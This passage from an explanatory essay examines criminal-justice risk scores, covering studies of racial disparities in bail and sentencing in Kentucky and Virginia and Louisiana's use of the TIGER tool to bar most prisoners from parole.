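Judges who don't use risk scores can be biased too. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* tests for bias by looking at defendants whom judges released but came close to detaining. If judges hold black defendants to a stricter standard, the black defendants in this group should offend less than the white ones, and the study found this in Miami and Philadelphia. The test avoids the problem of infra-marginality because it leaves out defendants whose cases were clear.

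In Kentucky, statewide racial disparities grew after the 2011 law, but Stevenson found no effect once she accounted for different trends in different regions. Judges in mostly white areas had changed their habits more than judges elsewhere. Suppose a rural county and a city each have 1,000 defendants and release 60 percent of them. The county has 900 white defendants and 100 black defendants, and the city has 500 of each. The release rate then rises to 70 percent in the county and 62 percent in the city, with no difference by race in either place. In the two places combined, 67 percent of white defendants are now released, compared with 63 percent of black defendants.

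This gap is real for the people affected, but a study of a single county would have missed it. Its remedy differs from that for a biased score, because the state could close the gap by persuading city judges to follow the same default. Albright's earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found a further cause. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

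Virginia's tool did not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low score than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration contributed most to the difference in scores, followed by employment, sex and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentences statewide, although they could not rule out a rise of up to 12 percent in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Judges had already sentenced black defendants more harshly, so the scores may have added little to the gap.

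The gap did widen among the judges who responded most to the tool, with black defendants' sentences growing by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. The scores and the way judges used them each explain part of this. Across the state, black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than white defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The researchers describe the analysis of the most responsive judges as exploratory, and its result is less certain than the statewide one.

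The original analysis of the Dane County trial found no statistically significant effect on racial fairness, but with one judge and fewer than 2,000 cases, the trial could have missed a modest effect. The child protection experiment is the only one of these four studies in which a tool clearly narrowed racial gaps.

This evidence doesn't support a general rule that tools make disparities worse or better than judges do. The Virginia tool's scores had much the same disparity in every courtroom, but its effect depended on how much judges used it and which defendants they chose to treat leniently, neither of which an audit of the scores alone would have found.

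### Louisiana's parole bar

Louisiana has gone furthest in removing that discretion. About a decade ago, the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University used a $1.75 million federal grant to build a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). According to an investigation by ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News, it was meant to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that the prisons could give them counselling, therapy and job training.

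The parole board began to consider the scores in 2018, as one factor among many. In 2024, under Governor Jeff Landry, the state abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August of that year. Another law required most people already in prison to have a low TIGER score to be eligible for parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores, though some of them would not have been eligible anyway. Seven experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

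Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was serving 20 years for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, officials told him that his moderate risk score had made him ineligible for parole. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, persuaded the parole board to release him. Allen has since worked full time as a truck driver and has not violated his parole.

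TIGER mostly uses facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, past work, marijuana convictions and earlier parole violations. It does not include anything the person has done in prison to reform. That omission makes some sense in a tool for assigning treatment, because officials need to know a person's risk before treatment begins, but it is a serious fault in a tool for deciding on release, which comes after treatment.

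Suppose that 40 percent of people with a moderate score reoffend if they get no treatment, and 25 percent do if they complete it. The tool gives them the same score whether or not they complete treatment. That score is right for assigning places in a programme, but when it is used to decide on parole, it is 15 percentage points too high for everyone who completed the programme. The better the programme works, the larger the error. Text-message reminders can produce the same kind of zombie prediction in bail courts, but here the error arises because the state used the tool for a new purpose, while the prisoners' records stayed the same.

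The consequences of an error changed too. If 40 of 100 people with a moderate score would reoffend, the other 60 are false positives. Under the original plan, those 60 would attend classes they did not need, but under the 2024 law they stay in prison. A cut-off that was sensible for the first purpose may not be sensible for the second, even if every probability is correct.

The number of people paroled fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month in the period after the law took effect in August 2024. A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News covers Landry's first two years in office, up to the start of 2026.

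| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole in 48 percent of hearings, it would have released 343 people in the second period. So about three-quarters of the fall in releases came from holding fewer hearings, and the rest from approving fewer of the people who got one. TIGER can explain only part of the drop in hearings, because the law also requires a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one, and the board says that a 2017 reform had already released many of the people with easier cases. In the law's first four and a half months, not counting people who never got a hearing date, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of a score, or about 16 a month, compared with the 74 or so it used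 to hold each month.

Legal scholars doubt that the rule is constitutional, because the US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the fact, and courts have traditionally counted the chance of parole as part of the sentence. Civil rights lawyers expect the rule to harm black prisoners most, who make up nearly two-thirds of the prison population, because work history and drug convictions partly reflect poverty and policing. There are no figures yet on how eligibility has changed by race.

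Landry has argued that people released early "come back into the system again and again". State figures show that 22 percent of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40 percent of those who served their full sentences. The board chose whom to release and presumably picked the safer prisoners, so the difference does not prove that parole reduces crime. But it suggests that the board could identify safer prisoners, which its members did partly by considering the conduct in prison that TIGER leaves out.

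Louisiana will find it hard to learn whether its bar on parole is a mistake, because it is no longer creating records of how people with moderate and high scores do on parole. These people will now leave prison only at the end of their sentences, when they are older and have no parole officer, so their records after release cannot show how they would have done on parole.
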